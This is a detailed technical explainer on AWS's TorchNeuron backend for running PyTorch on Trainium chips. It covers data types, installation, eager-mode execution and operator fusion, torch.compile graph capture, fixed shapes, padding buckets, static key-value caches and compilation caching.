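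A model can therefore run on TorchNeuron even if Trainium doesn't do all the work. Amazon's demonstration that a script "learned the same things at the same rate" on two chips could have included fallbacks without changing the result. Anyone testing a model can look for fallbacks by reading the warnings and measuring the running time. AWS publishes a table of supported operators, with instructions for detecting fallbacks. Compiled code doesn't fall back by default. If `torch.compile` captures an operation that the Neuron backend can't translate, compilation fails.

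### Number formats and their effect on results

A tensor's data type determines how many bits each number takes up and how the chip uses them. TorchNeuron supports the types that most neural networks need, but it doesn't treat all of them as a GPU does:

| Type | Typical use | On TorchNeuron |
|---|---|---|
| `bfloat16` | Training and inference | Supported; AWS's baseline for training |
| `float16`, `float32` | Training and inference | Supported |
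| `float64` | Scientific calculations | Runs as `float32` |
| `int64` | Word numbers, positions in a table | Native for supported operators, according to AWS |
| FP8, MXFP8 | Faster, smaller models | Trainium3 only |

The 16-bit type `bfloat16` covers almost the same range as the 32-bit `float32`, but keeps only two or three significant digits. Neural networks usually tolerate the lost precision. Developers often combine the two types through `torch.autocast`, which uses `bfloat16` for operations such as matrix multiplication and `float32` where rounding errors would do more damage. AWS says its automatic conversions follow the conventions PyTorch uses on CUDA, so a model that trains well in mixed precision on a GPU has a good chance of doing so on Trainium.

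The treatment of `float64` is riskier. `float64` keeps about 16 significant digits, while `float32` keeps about seven. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 in `float32` gives 16,777,216 again, because `float32` can't represent 16,777,217. Anything above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ also becomes infinity in `float32`, whereas `float64` goes up to about 10³⁰⁸.

Most AI models never use `float64`, so their developers won't notice. It matters more in physics simulations, some statistical methods and running totals of many numbers. It can also affect `gradcheck`, PyTorch's tool for checking gradients, which changes an input by one millionth and measures the effect. Near 1, that change is only about eight times the gap between neighboring `float32` values, so rounding can make a correct gradient look wrong.

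Apple's `mps` backend raises an error for `float64` tensors, which is less convenient but safer. On Trainium, the simplest precaution is to explicitly move tensors to the CPU for any calculation that needs `float64`.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about `int64`, PyTorch's default type for whole numbers. The overview says supported operators run it natively, but the Neuron 2.33.0 release notes say the compiler still converts 64-bit integers to a smaller type by default. Both could be right if TorchNeuron overrides the compiler's setting. The conversion doesn't affect the numbers that represent words in a language model, which rarely exceed a few hundred thousand. But a 32-bit integer can't exceed about 2.1 billion, so a timestamp in milliseconds or an index into a very large tensor might not fit.

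AWS plans to make native 64-bit arithmetic the compiler's default in the next release. Operations that don't support it will then cause an error, so some programs that now compile may stop compiling. Developers who need more time can keep the current behaviour with two compiler options, `--native-int64=disabled` and `--implicit-integer-downcast=all`.

Version 2.33.0 also changed what happens when a program converts an integer to a type too small to hold it. For example, the type `int8` holds values from −128 to 127. The compiler used to convert 200 to 127, the nearest value available, but it now converts 200 to −56, wrapping around to the bottom of the range. This matches what PyTorch does on a CPU, and a port is easier to check if both devices give the same answer.

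Complex numbers, which audio and signal-processing code uses for Fourier transforms, are also worth testing. The overview lists them as natively supported, but according to AWS's August release notes, the compiler supports 30 operations on the main complex type.

TorchNeuron supports two 8-bit floating-point formats, FP8 and MXFP8, only on Trainium3. MXFP8 also gives each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, which lets the block represent very large or very small values. Amazon's specifications for Trainium2 list a peak 8-bit speed about twice its 16-bit speed, but Trainium2 customers can't get that speedup with PyTorch's standard FP8 types.

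The restriction also increases memory use. At 16 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs 140 gigabytes, so it requires at least two Trainium2 chips instead of one.

### Installing TorchNeuron

AWS offers three ways to install TorchNeuron on a Trn2 or Trn3 server. A ready-made machine image takes about five minutes to set up, a container about ten, and a manual installation about fifteen. AWS recommends the machine image for most people. A container packages the software so that it runs the same way on different servers, but the server itself still needs Amazon's driver.

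Manual installation supports Ubuntu 26.04, Ubuntu 24.04 and Amazon Linux 2023, with Python 3.12, 3.13 or 3.14. These are more options than the Korean forum post reported in October, but AWS's containers still come only with Ubuntu 26.04.

A developer first installs the Neuron driver, runtime and tools through the operating system's package manager. Training across several servers also requires a network driver. The Python packages come next. On Ubuntu 24.04 the commands are essentially these, with the two repository addresses replaced by names:

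```bash
python3.12 -m venv neuron_env
source neuron_env/bin/activate
python -m pip install "torch-neuronx==2.14.*" "neuronx-cc==2.*" nki \
    --extra-index-url "$NEURON_REPO" \
    --extra-index-url "$PYTORCH_CPU_REPO"
```

`neuronx-cc` is Amazon's compiler, and `nki` is Amazon's language for hand-written kernels. `NEURON_REPO` stands for the address of Amazon's package repository, which is required because the `torch-neuronx` entry on PyPI, the public index that Python's installer uses by default, is an empty placeholder. The other address supplies the CPU-only build of PyTorch.

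For a missing module, AWS's troubleshooting advice for the machine image includes running `pip install --force-reinstall torch-neuronx`. This command omits the address of Amazon's repository, so it works only if pip's settings already contain that address. Someone who followed the manual commands above would have to add it again.

To check the installation, AWS tells developers to print the package versions and run `neuron-ls`, which lists the chips. The correct PyTorch version reads `2.14.0+cpu`. The "cpu" ending identifies the underlying PyTorch build and isn't an error. The sample output in the Ubuntu 24.04 instructions can be confusing because it shows version 2.9.0, which belongs to the old XLA-based software. It also lists chips with two cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, which matches the first Trainium, which TorchNeuron doesn't support.

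Printing `torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()` is a more direct check. If the output is `neuron`, PyTorch has found the backend, and a script that requests an accelerator will get Trainium.

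## Running operations one at a time in eager mode

A script that never calls `torch.compile` runs on Trainium in eager mode, as it would on a GPU. But a Trainium chip can only run compiled files, so TorchNeuron must produce one for each operator. This makes the first run of a model slower than later ones.

### From operator to compiled file

Take the multiplication `x @ w`, where both tensors are 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in `bfloat16` on the `neuron` device. Going by AWS's description, it reaches the chip like this:

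1. PyTorch's dispatcher calls Amazon's version of the operator.
2. TorchNeuron translates the operator into StableHLO, a standard intermediate language for tensor programs.
3. If the cache already holds a compiled copy, TorchNeuron uses that. Otherwise Amazon's compiler turns the StableHLO into a NEFF, and TorchNeuron stores the file for next time.
4. TorchNeuron puts the work in a queue for the chip and hands Python a tensor with the right shape and data type. The chip may not have calculated its values yet.
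5. Python goes on to the next line, and the chip runs the NEFF once it has finished the work ahead of it.

In StableHLO, the operator comes down to a single instruction:

```mlir
%2 = stablehlo.dot_general %0, %1, contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
   : (tensor<4096x4096xbf16>, tensor<4096x4096xbf16>) -> tensor<4096x4096xbf16>
```

Here `%0` and `%1` are the two inputs and `%2` is the result. The second line gives the exact size and number format of all three. Changing `x` to 2,048 rows, or switching from `bfloat16` to `float32`, would produce a different StableHLO program that needs its own NEFF.

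StableHLO grew out of XLA's own intermediate language, so Amazon has dropped PyTorch/XLA without abandoning everything that came with it.

### The wait for a new shape

The layer `torch.relu(x @ w + b)` needs three NEFFs the first time it runs, one each for the matrix multiplication, the addition and `relu`. A model with 80 of these layers, all the same size, needs only those three for its forward pass because the layers can share them. The backward pass and parameter updates require more NEFFs. After the first training step, the cache holds all the NEFFs that step used, so the compiler doesn't need to run again unless a shape changes.

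AWS's overview gives no compile time for a single operator. Compiling a simple model takes one to two minutes in an older inference workflow, according to AWS, and compiling a large model takes 30 to 60 minutes on the earlier software, according to Hugging Face's *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation*. A single operator is far less work to compile, but a model can use many of them. If a training step had 300 different combinations of operator and shape, and each took one second to compile, the first step would spend five minutes compiling. TorchNeuron keeps compiled files on disk, so restarting the script should not repeat the wait.

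A new tensor shape can bring back the wait for compilation. If the last batch of a data set is smaller than the rest, the compiler starts work again at the end of the first pass through the data, after the training speed seemed to have settled. The operators that update the parameters can reuse their existing NEFFs, because their tensor shapes don't depend on the batch size. The developer can avoid the second wait by setting `drop_last=True` in PyTorch's data loader, which leaves out the incomplete batch.

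Text generation is a worse case. The simplest implementation is a loop that adds each new token to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. The input length changes at every step, so a 500-token answer could require compiling at all 500 steps. Software for serving models avoids this by keeping shapes fixed.

A GPU has no comparable delay in eager mode, because most of its kernels are compiled before the developer installs them. On Nvidia's chips, jifengwu2k explains, the dispatcher passes operators to existing kernels and to libraries such as cuBLAS, for matrix arithmetic, and cuDNN, for other common neural-network operations. These kernels usually take the sizes of their inputs as arguments, so the same compiled code can multiply matrices of many sizes.

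Amazon's compiler plans for exact matrix sizes instead. It works out in advance how to cut the matrices into pieces that fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and when to move each piece. This can produce a good program for that size, but the developer has to wait for it. The wait hardly matters for a training run that lasts a week, but it matters more to a researcher who tries twenty different layer widths in a day and has to wait for each one.

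### How Python gets ahead of the chip

In eager mode, each operator immediately joins a queue, on both Trainium chips and GPUs. AWS writes that eager operations "execute immediately", and jifengwu2k uses much the same words for GPUs, but only the queueing is immediate. The queue is deliberate, since Python is slow and the chip would otherwise sit idle while Python prepared the next operator.

Suppose Python needs 20 microseconds to issue an operator and the chip needs 200 to run it. After 2 milliseconds, Python has issued 100 operators and the chip has finished about ten. The chip always has work waiting, so all 100 operators finish in about 20 milliseconds. If Python waited for each result before issuing the next operator, they would take 22 milliseconds.

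With small tensors, Python is the bottleneck. If the chip needs only 2 microseconds per operator, it spends about 90% of its time waiting for Python, and a faster chip would make almost no difference.

The XLA-based software also let Python run ahead of the chip, but the chip did nothing until the script marked the end of a step. With TorchNeuron's queue, the chip can start as soon as the first operator is ready, without the script marking a step.

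Python has to wait when the script needs a tensor's actual values. If the script prints a tensor, for example, TorchNeuron waits for the chip to calculate it and then copies the values to the host. Python issues no new operations during this time, so the queue empties and the chip sits idle until Python issues more. A CPU fallback interrupts the queue in the same way.

GPU programmers have this problem too. NVIDIA's *Writing Sync-Free Code* lists common causes of needless waiting, including debug prints left in the code and unnecessary calls to `.item()`, which turns a one-number tensor into an ordinary Python number. The usual remedy of printing the loss every hundred steps instead of every step also works on Trainium.

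### What researchers get from eager mode

Someone who is designing a new model spends much of the time finding out why it doesn't work. Suppose that training produces NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer gives for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. NaN spreads through nearly every calculation that uses it, so by the time it shows up in the loss, its origin could be anywhere in the model. In eager mode the researcher can put a check in the middle of the layer:

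```python
h = x @ w + b
if torch.isnan(h).any():
    breakpoint()
y = torch.relu(h)
```

The `if` makes Python wait until the chip has calculated `h`. If `h` contains a NaN, `breakpoint()` pauses the program and opens a prompt, where the researcher can look at `h`, check whether `w` or `x` was already faulty, and try other calculations on the same data. A loop that runs until an error falls below some threshold also works, because Python can read the error's value and either continue or stop.

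The earlier software required a separate "eager debug mode" to step through operators one by one, according to AWS's *How to debug models in PyTorch NeuronX*. That fits with Chen and Patel's description of it as having no first-class eager mode, since the mode it had was only for debugging.

Debugging compiled code on Trainium can still be awkward. In one of AWS's examples, adding a line to print a tensor's shape in a compiled model makes the compiler stop with an internal error about "too many partition dimensions". In eager mode, the same line causes no error. It also doesn't make Python wait, because the tensor object on the host already holds the shape.

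TorchNeuron's eager mode is not quite as convenient as eager mode on a GPU. A researcher at a breakpoint often runs operations that the model doesn't, such as taking the maximum of one column or comparing two slices of a tensor. If one of these involves a new operator or a new shape, the researcher has to wait for it to compile, whereas a GPU would normally return the result at once. The inconvenience depends on how long small operators take to compile, which anyone with access to a Trainium server can measure in a few minutes.

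Chen and Patel's team used Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and called the experience "great", though they ran into a couple of bugs and consider the software far less mature than CUDA. They were judging all of Amazon's PyTorch software, including its compiled mode.

### Fusing operators while they wait

Running operators separately is also wasteful, because one kernel may write a result to memory only for the next to read it straight back. TorchNeuron's optional Adaptive Eager Execution feature reduces this waste. While the chip is busy, TorchNeuron searches the queue of waiting operators and fuses each suitable sequence into one operator, keeping the original order.

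The layer from before shows how much memory traffic this can save. If `x` and `w` are 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in `bfloat16`, the result has 16,777,216 entries of two bytes each, which is 32 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). Each intermediate result is the same size. If they all pass through the chip's main memory, the traffic for results is:

| Operator | Separately | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | writes 32 MiB | nothing |
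| Addition | reads 32 MiB, writes 32 MiB | nothing |
| `relu` | reads 32 MiB, writes 32 MiB | writes 32 MiB |
| Total | 160 MiB | 32 MiB |

The fused version calculates a small piece of the product, then adds `b` and applies `relu` while that piece is still in the fast memory beside the arithmetic units, before writing it out. According to Biran's slides, the compiler "might" send a result back to main memory between operators, so 160 MiB is the worst case.

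Traffic for results falls by 80%, but running time falls by much less. The chip also has to read `x` and `w`, another 64 MiB, and the multiplication takes far longer than the other two operators. At the peak speeds in Amazon's specifications, a Trainium3 chip needs about 205 microseconds for the multiplication in 16-bit arithmetic. Moving the extra 128 MiB takes about 27 microseconds, so fusion would make the layer roughly 12% faster to complete. On Trainium2, which has the same 16-bit peak but slower memory, the extra traffic takes 46 microseconds and the saving is about 18%. (A single NeuronCore has about an eighth of the chip's speed and bandwidth, so all these times would be longer on one core, but the percentages would be about the same.)

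Fusion helps most when operators do too little arithmetic to keep the chip busy while data moves to and from memory. Five entry-by-entry operators in a row, each reading and writing one 32 MiB tensor, move 320 MiB when run separately and 64 MiB when fused. On Trainium3, moving that data takes 68 microseconds separately and 14 microseconds fused. Real models contain many such operators. NVIDIA's *Operation fuser API*, on fusing GPU operators, lists activation functions, such as `relu`, and normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard range. Low-precision training adds more because it repeatedly converts numbers between formats.

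The way a script uses its intermediate results limits the saving. In `torch.relu(x @ w + b)`, nothing refers to the sum afterward, so the chip doesn't need to store it. But if the script assigns the sum to a variable `h`, as the debugging example does, later code might read `h`, so the chip has to write it to memory. Training can also require storing the sum. PyTorch can calculate gradients for `relu` from its output alone, but for GELU, a smoother function that many language models use, it needs the input, which in this layer is the sum. If the sum has to be stored for either reason, the traffic for results is at least 64 MiB.

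Fusion also can't do much for a model whose operators are so small that the chip finishes each one before Python issues the next, because there may be nothing in the queue to fuse. TorchNeuron could hold operators back until several had gathered, but AWS doesn't explain whether it does this, or which sequences it treats as suitable for fusion.

### Small numerical differences

AWS warns that fusion can change the precision of intermediate results and so cause small numerical differences. The reason is rounding. Between 256 and 512, `bfloat16` can represent only even numbers. Suppose that one entry of `x @ w` is exactly 256.75 and the matching entry of `b` is 0.5, so the correct sum is 257.25:

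- **Separate operators:** the multiplication rounds 256.75 to 256 when it stores the result. The addition gets 256.5 and rounds that to 256.
- **One fused operator**, if it keeps the product in 32 bits: the addition gets 257.25, which rounds to 258.

Fusion gives the more accurate result here because it rounds once instead of twice. Either result is usually good enough for a neural network. The difference matters more when checking a port from a GPU, because a test for identical numbers can fail even though nothing is wrong. A test that allows a small margin of error is more suitable, and it helps to run it first with fusion off.

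Besides making the script wait, printing an intermediate result can prevent fusion. If a script prints the result of `x @ w + b` before applying `relu`, TorchNeuron has to finish the sum first and can't fuse it with what follows. Because fusion affects rounding, adding a print can slightly change later results, so a tiny discrepancy may shift or disappear when a developer adds a print to investigate it. AWS has described Adaptive Eager Execution as preserving "functional accuracy and debuggability", which is fair for most bugs, but bugs that depend on the last digit are easier to find with the feature off.

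### Turning it on and measuring the gain

The launch post by Bshara, Hundt, Diamant and colleagues advertises a "new adaptive eager mode with improved performance". According to AWS's documentation, the feature is off by default. A developer who installs TorchNeuron and runs a script therefore gets the plain version, with every operator separate, unless they set an environment variable before the script starts:

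```bash
TORCH_NEURONX_ENABLE_CONCATENATION=1 python train.py
```

Having this setting off by default is sensible for a beta, because new users get the more predictable behavior. But published speeds for eager mode on Trainium are hard to interpret unless the tester reports the setting.

Hundt (2026) writes in *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* that runtime optimizations and AI-driven testing help PyTorch models run efficiently and reliably on Trainium. Hundt is one of the engineers who signed the launch post, so this is the developers' own assessment. Judging by the arithmetic above, the gain from fusion will probably vary widely between models, from cutting about a tenth of the running time of a layer dominated by a large multiplication to making a chain of small steps run several times faster.

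Developers can measure it for their own model by timing the same script with the setting on and off. The timing needs some care, because the first steps include compilation and Python runs ahead of the chip:

```python
for _ in range(5):
    train_step()                    # compiles and fills the cache
torch.accelerator.synchronize()     # waits for the chip to finish

start = time.perf_counter()
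for _ in range(100):
    train_step()
torch.accelerator.synchronize()
print((time.perf_counter() - start) / 100)
```

Without the second `synchronize()`, the script might measure only how quickly Python fills the queue, which could make a slow model look fast. The batches should all have the same shape, or the measured time will include compilation again.

AWS says that with Adaptive Eager Execution on, eager mode performs well "without compilation overhead". AWS also says that every operator compiles on first use, so the phrase probably means that eager mode avoids the longer wait for the compiler to process a whole model. A fused sequence probably also needs its own compiled file, in which case turning the feature on would make the first run slow again.

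A developer can also run most of a model in eager mode and use `torch.compile` only on the parts that take the most time. AWS's example is FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing variants of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others.

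## Compiling a whole model with torch.compile

In eager mode, Amazon's compiler works on one operator at a time. `torch.compile` instead passes the compiler a graph of the whole model, or of any function the developer chooses, which the compiler turns into a single NEFF. The model usually runs faster afterward, but the first call takes longer. PyTorch must also be able to turn the code into a graph, and the tensor shapes must stay fixed.

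### The four stages

AWS describes the route from Python to the chip like this:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| TorchDynamo | Python bytecode | An FX graph, PyTorch's format for a list of connected operators |
| AOT Autograd | The FX graph | Separate forward and backward graphs |
| Neuron backend | The forward and backward graphs | StableHLO programs |
| Neuron compiler (`neuronx-cc`) | The StableHLO programs | One NEFF for each graph |

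TorchDynamo starts when the script first calls the compiled model. By then Python has translated the source code into bytecode, the simple instructions that its interpreter runs. TorchDynamo goes through these instructions and collects the tensor operations without running them on the chip. For the layer `torch.relu(x @ w + b)`, the graph is roughly:

```python
def forward(x, w, b):
    matmul = x @ w
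    add = matmul + b
    relu = torch.relu(add)
    return (relu,)
```

This looks much like the original because the layer contains only tensor operations. In a larger model, TorchDynamo also follows function calls and unrolls loops, so a loop over 80 layers becomes one long list of operators. The graph records each tensor's exact shape and number format, according to *how pytorch handles dynamic tensor shapes* by FuriosaAI, a Korean maker of AI chips. TorchDynamo also creates guards, which are quick checks that the graph still fits the next time the script calls the model. A guard might check that `x` still has 4,096 rows.

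In eager mode, autograd builds its record while the model runs, and the backward operators reach the chip one by one. AOT ("ahead of time") Autograd works out the backward pass before either pass has run, so Amazon's compiler can optimize it as a whole too. AOT Autograd also determines which tensors the forward graph has to save for the backward graph, in this case `x` and the output of `relu`. Inference with gradients turned off needs only a forward graph.

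The Neuron backend then translates both graphs into StableHLO, using its own copy of an importer from the open-source project torch-mlir. An NKI kernel can go into the graph as a single custom operator. `neuronx-cc` then compiles each graph into a NEFF, so training a model that TorchDynamo captures in one piece requires two NEFFs.

These files don't necessarily cover the whole training step. In Bshara and colleagues' example training loop, the script calls `model.compile()` but calculates the loss and updates the parameters outside the model, so those operators still run in eager mode. The XLA-based software put the entire step into one graph. To get closer to that with TorchNeuron, a developer can compile a function that includes the loss and compile the optimizer's update separately.

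### What a whole graph makes possible

With the full graph, the compiler can fuse operators anywhere in the model, not only those in a queue. It can also replace a group of operators with something that takes less compute.

AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Graph Compiler* (2026) give the example of models that look up the numbers for each word by multiplying a table by a "one-hot" matrix. Each row of this matrix has a 1 in the column for its word and zeros everywhere else. For 1,024 words and a vocabulary of 128,000, the matrix takes up 262 megabytes in `bfloat16`. If the table has 4,096 columns, the multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion operations, or 1.6 milliseconds at Trainium3's 16-bit peak.

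Since August 2026, the compiler has recognized this pattern and copied only the 1,024 rows it needs, about 8 megabytes. It couldn't do this if it received the multiplication by itself, because the multiplication alone doesn't show that one of the matrices will be nearly all zeros.

Since July, the compiler has also been able to use the whole graph to schedule transfers from main memory earlier, so the chip can load one layer's parameters while it is still calculating the previous layer. `torch.compile` also reduces Python's work, because Python checks the guards and issues one file instead of issuing each operator separately. If issuing an operator takes 20 microseconds, a model with 2,000 operators needs at least 40 milliseconds per forward pass in eager mode, even if the chip could finish in 15 milliseconds.

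The first two stages are the same on an Nvidia GPU. The graph then normally goes to TorchInductor, PyTorch's default compiler, which divides it into groups of operators and generates a kernel for each group. It writes most of these in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels, and often calls Nvidia's libraries for large matrix multiplications. TorchInductor produces a series of kernels and the code to launch them, whereas a captured graph on Trainium becomes one NEFF.

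Trainium users don't benefit from the years of work on TorchInductor, because TorchNeuron doesn't use it. A model that becomes twice as fast with `torch.compile` on a GPU may speed up by more or less than that on Trainium, depending on how well Amazon's compiler handles it.

### When PyTorch can't capture the code

TorchDynamo runs before the chip has calculated anything, so it has trouble with an `if` statement that depends on a result:

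```python
def forward(self, x):
    h = torch.relu(x @ self.w1)
    if h.sum() > 100:
        h = h / 10
    return h @ self.w2
```

The sum doesn't have a value yet, so TorchDynamo can't tell whether the division belongs in the graph. It inserts a graph break, and the model runs in pieces:

1. The chip runs a first graph, which ends with the comparison `h.sum() > 100`.
2. Python waits for the answer and chooses a branch.
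3. TorchDynamo captures the rest of the function along that branch as a second graph, which Amazon's compiler turns into another NEFF.

The output is still correct, but the chip has to write `h` to main memory between the two graphs, the compiler can't optimize across them, and Python has to wait for the chip on every call. *GraphMend* (2025), a paper on removing graph breaks by rewriting the source code, describes how a single forward function can be split into several graphs, with eager execution between them.

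PyTorch compiles only the branch that the program takes, so compilation can also delay a run long after it starts. If the sum first exceeds 100 after six hours of training, the run pauses while the compiler works on the other branch.

In this case the developer can avoid the break by replacing the `if` with a tensor operation:

```python
h = torch.where(h.sum() > 100, h / 10, h)
```

The chip now does the division every time and discards the result when it isn't needed. This wastes a little arithmetic, but the function stays in one graph.

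TorchDynamo can handle an `if` without a break when the condition depends on a setting or a tensor's shape, because it can evaluate the condition immediately and add a guard. PyTorch's troubleshooting guide lists other common causes of breaks, including many of Python's built-in functions and functions written in C.

Operators whose output size depends on the data can also cause problems. `x[x > 0]` keeps only the positive entries, so its result can change size on every call even if `x` always has the same shape. TorchDynamo normally breaks the graph there, and the operators after it can receive a new shape on each call. `torch.where(x > 0, x, 0)` keeps the original shape, but the developer then has to make sure the zeros don't affect later calculations, such as an average.

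By default, a graph break doesn't stop the program, so a developer can easily miss one. Setting `fullgraph=True` makes PyTorch raise an error at a graph break. AWS recommends this setting for best performance, and Modal (2025), a cloud computing company, suggests using it to find and fix breaks.

If TorchDynamo captures an operator but the Neuron backend can't translate it into StableHLO, compilation fails by default, whatever the value of `fullgraph`. A model that runs in eager mode with a few CPU fallbacks may therefore stop with an error once the developer adds `torch.compile`.

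One way around this is to put the operator in a small function marked with `@torch.compiler.disable`. PyTorch leaves that function out of the graph and runs it in eager mode, where the operator can fall back to the CPU. This creates a graph break and copies data to the host and back, so it is best for an operator that runs once per pass rather than in every layer.

If it isn't clear which stage has failed, PyTorch's guidance is to test the stages one at a time. `backend="eager"` uses only TorchDynamo to capture the graph, which PyTorch then runs normally. `backend="aot_eager"` adds AOT Autograd. If both work and `backend="neuron"` fails, the cause is probably in Amazon's part of the compilation process.

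### Fixed shapes and padding

Amazon's compiler needs the exact size of every tensor in the graph. If one dimension is open, it stops with an error, even if the program sets an upper limit for that dimension, according to AWS's *NCC_EMOD025*, the help page for this error. The solution is to turn off dynamic shapes:

```python
model = torch.compile(model, backend="neuron", dynamic=False)
```

The sample code on the help page names the backend `neuronx`, so anyone copying it for TorchNeuron should change that to `neuron`.

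The setting matters because PyTorch's default behavior suits GPUs. PyTorch compiles the first call for exact sizes. When a size changes, it compiles again with that dimension as a variable, so the second version can handle many sizes. NVIDIA's *Torch Inductor AOT Backend Guide* describes a tool that automatically marks the batch size and image dimensions as variable and saves one compiled model for later use. On Trainium, a variable dimension leads to the error above. The training loop from Bshara and colleagues doesn't set `dynamic=False`, which should be fine as long as every batch has the same shape.

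With `dynamic=False`, each new shape needs its own compilation. A service that receives prompts of 100 different lengths would need 100 compilations, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. By default, however, PyTorch keeps at most eight compiled versions of a function. After that, it runs new shapes in eager mode, or raises an error if the developer has set `fullgraph=True`.

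The usual remedy, as with the XLA-based software, is to pad every prompt to one of a few lengths, called buckets. With buckets of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the service needs five compilations, or 25 minutes at the same speed. The amount of padding depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | Padded length | Share of positions wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 128 | 22% |
| 600 tokens | 1,024 | 41% |
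| 1,000 tokens | 1,024 | 2% |
| 1,100 tokens | 2,048 | 46% |

For the 600-token prompt, the chip does at least 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the text requires. When each bucket is twice as long as the one before, padding makes up less than half of the padded input for any prompt longer than 64 tokens. Adding a bucket at 768 tokens would reduce that share to 22% for the 600-token prompt, but it would require a sixth compilation.

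The batch size has to be fixed too. A model compiled for a batch of four can't process a batch of two or six, according to AWS's *Padding and Batching with Block KV*. AWS's *Compilation*, a guide to serving models with vLLM, counts each combination of length and batch size as a separate NEFF, so five lengths and four batch sizes would need 20. AWS suggests one bucket during development, for a quick start, and several in production to match the prompts users send.

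Padding takes only a few lines of code:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

buckets = [128, 256, 512, 1024, 2048]

def pad_prompt(tokens):                                # one row, on the CPU
    length = tokens.shape[1]
    size = next(b for b in buckets if b >= length)
    mask = (torch.arange(size) < length)[None]         # True for real tokens
    return F.pad(tokens, (0, size - length)), mask
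```

The mask marks the real tokens so the model can ignore the padding. The script should pad the prompt before moving it to the chip. If `tokens` were already on the `neuron` device, the padding operator would run there in eager mode and need compiling for every new prompt length, which padding is meant to prevent.

Padding is less of a problem in training, where developers can often join short texts end to end until they fill a fixed length. This technique, called packing, wastes few positions, but the mask has to stop the model from relating words in one text to words in another.

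### The static key-value cache

Padding the prompt solves only part of the problem for a language model, because the text gets longer with every token the model generates. For each token, every attention layer calculates a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model needs again to process later tokens. Software for generating text saves them in a key-value (KV) cache so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate them for the whole text at each step.

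Hugging Face's models normally use a dynamic cache, which grows by one position per token. After a 600-token prompt, the cache holds 600 positions, then 601, then 602. On Trainium, each new length is a new shape to compile.

A static cache has its full size from the start, for instance 2,048 positions. At each step the chip writes the new key and value into the next free position, and a mask excludes the empty ones. The model receives one new token and a cache of 2,048 positions at every step, so one compiled graph can generate the whole answer. With the five prompt lengths above, a service for one user at a time needs six forward graphs in total. *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* reports that Hugging Face and AWS strongly recommend a static cache along with padding.

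A custom generation loop should keep the current position in a tensor. With `dynamic=False`, PyTorch treats a Python integer as a fixed part of the graph, so a position stored as an integer would trigger a new compilation at each step.

Static caches are useful on GPUs too. The blog post *HuggingFace KV cache* (2025) tested a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, by generating 200 tokens. Switching from a dynamic to a static cache raised the speed from 31 to 143 tokens a second on an Nvidia A100, but lowered it from 26 to 21 on the older T4. PyTorch warned that it was skipping compilation on the T4, which doesn't natively support `bfloat16`. The gain on the A100 therefore probably came from compiling the model, which a static cache makes practical, rather than from the cache itself.

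The disadvantage is memory. Take a model with 32 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers for every token. In a 16-bit format, one position takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

so a 2,048-position cache needs 268 megabytes for each user. If a conversation ends after 700 tokens, about two thirds of that was never used. vLLM reduces this waste by dividing the cache into small blocks and assigning them as the text grows.

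Developers should also compare the compiled model's output with eager mode, because Amazon's compiler has had bugs in the operations that a static cache needs. The October release fixed one bug that wrongly removed some in-place copies within a cache and another that could produce NaN when a mask excluded every position.

### Reusing compiled files

While a script is running, PyTorch reuses a compiled graph whenever its guards pass. To avoid repeating all the work after a restart, TorchNeuron keeps two caches on disk. One holds StableHLO programs, which eager mode and `torch.compile` share, and the other holds NEFFs. PyTorch can optionally save TorchDynamo's results as well.

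TorchNeuron looks up a NEFF by the contents of the lowered program, the compiler's settings and the compiler's version. This has some practical consequences:

- **New parameter values** don't require compilation. The parameters are inputs to the graph, so a NEFF stays valid while training changes them.
- **Renaming a variable** shouldn't require a new NEFF either, if the lowered program stays the same.
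- **A new shape, number format or compiler option** does. So does a change to the model that alters its operators.
- **A new compiler version** makes every existing NEFF unusable for new runs. A team that installs every SDK release therefore has to compile all its models again each time the compiler changes.

Setting `TORCH_NEURONX_NEFF_CACHE_DIR` to a shared directory lets several servers use the same NEFF cache. One server compiles the model, and the others load the result. This is particularly useful for a service that adds servers when demand rises, because a new server could otherwise spend its first half hour compiling. The variable doesn't control the vLLM plugin's cache, which is separate and has its own settings.

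The machine that compiles a model doesn't need a Trainium chip. TorchNeuron has a compile-only mode, which a developer can use on an ordinary server:

```bash
export TORCH_NEURONX_NEFF_CACHE_DIR=/shared/neff
export TORCH_NEURONX_COMPILE_ONLY=1
export NEURON_RT_FAKE_INSTANCE_TYPE="$TARGET"
python train.py
```

`TARGET` stands for the type of Trainium server that will later run the model. On that server, the customer uses the same cache directory but leaves out the other two settings. The customer doesn't pay for Trainium chips while the compiler runs, and an automated test can find compilation errors before anyone rents a Trainium server.

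In this mode the chip's operators never run, so the tensors don't contain real results. A script that branches on a tensor's value, or generates text until the model produces an end marker, can't run as it normally would. A short script that calls the model once for each shape the service will use is safer.

### How long compilation takes

AWS's *Compilation Cache*, which covers the vLLM plugin, says that compiling a large graph sometimes takes more than several minutes. Compilation can be slow on other hardware too. PyTorch's troubleshooting guide warns that larger models can take 30 minutes to a few hours to compile.

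The most useful figure for a particular model's compile time may be in Hugging Face's public table of models tested on Trainium. Corvoysier explains that the table lists each test's total running time, including compilation. That total is an upper limit on the compile time for that test on Hugging Face's machine, but compilation might take longer with other input shapes.

AWS reports that, in its internal tests, the October compiler release was more than 20 times faster at compiling the backward graph of a large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. AWS does not give the actual compile times.

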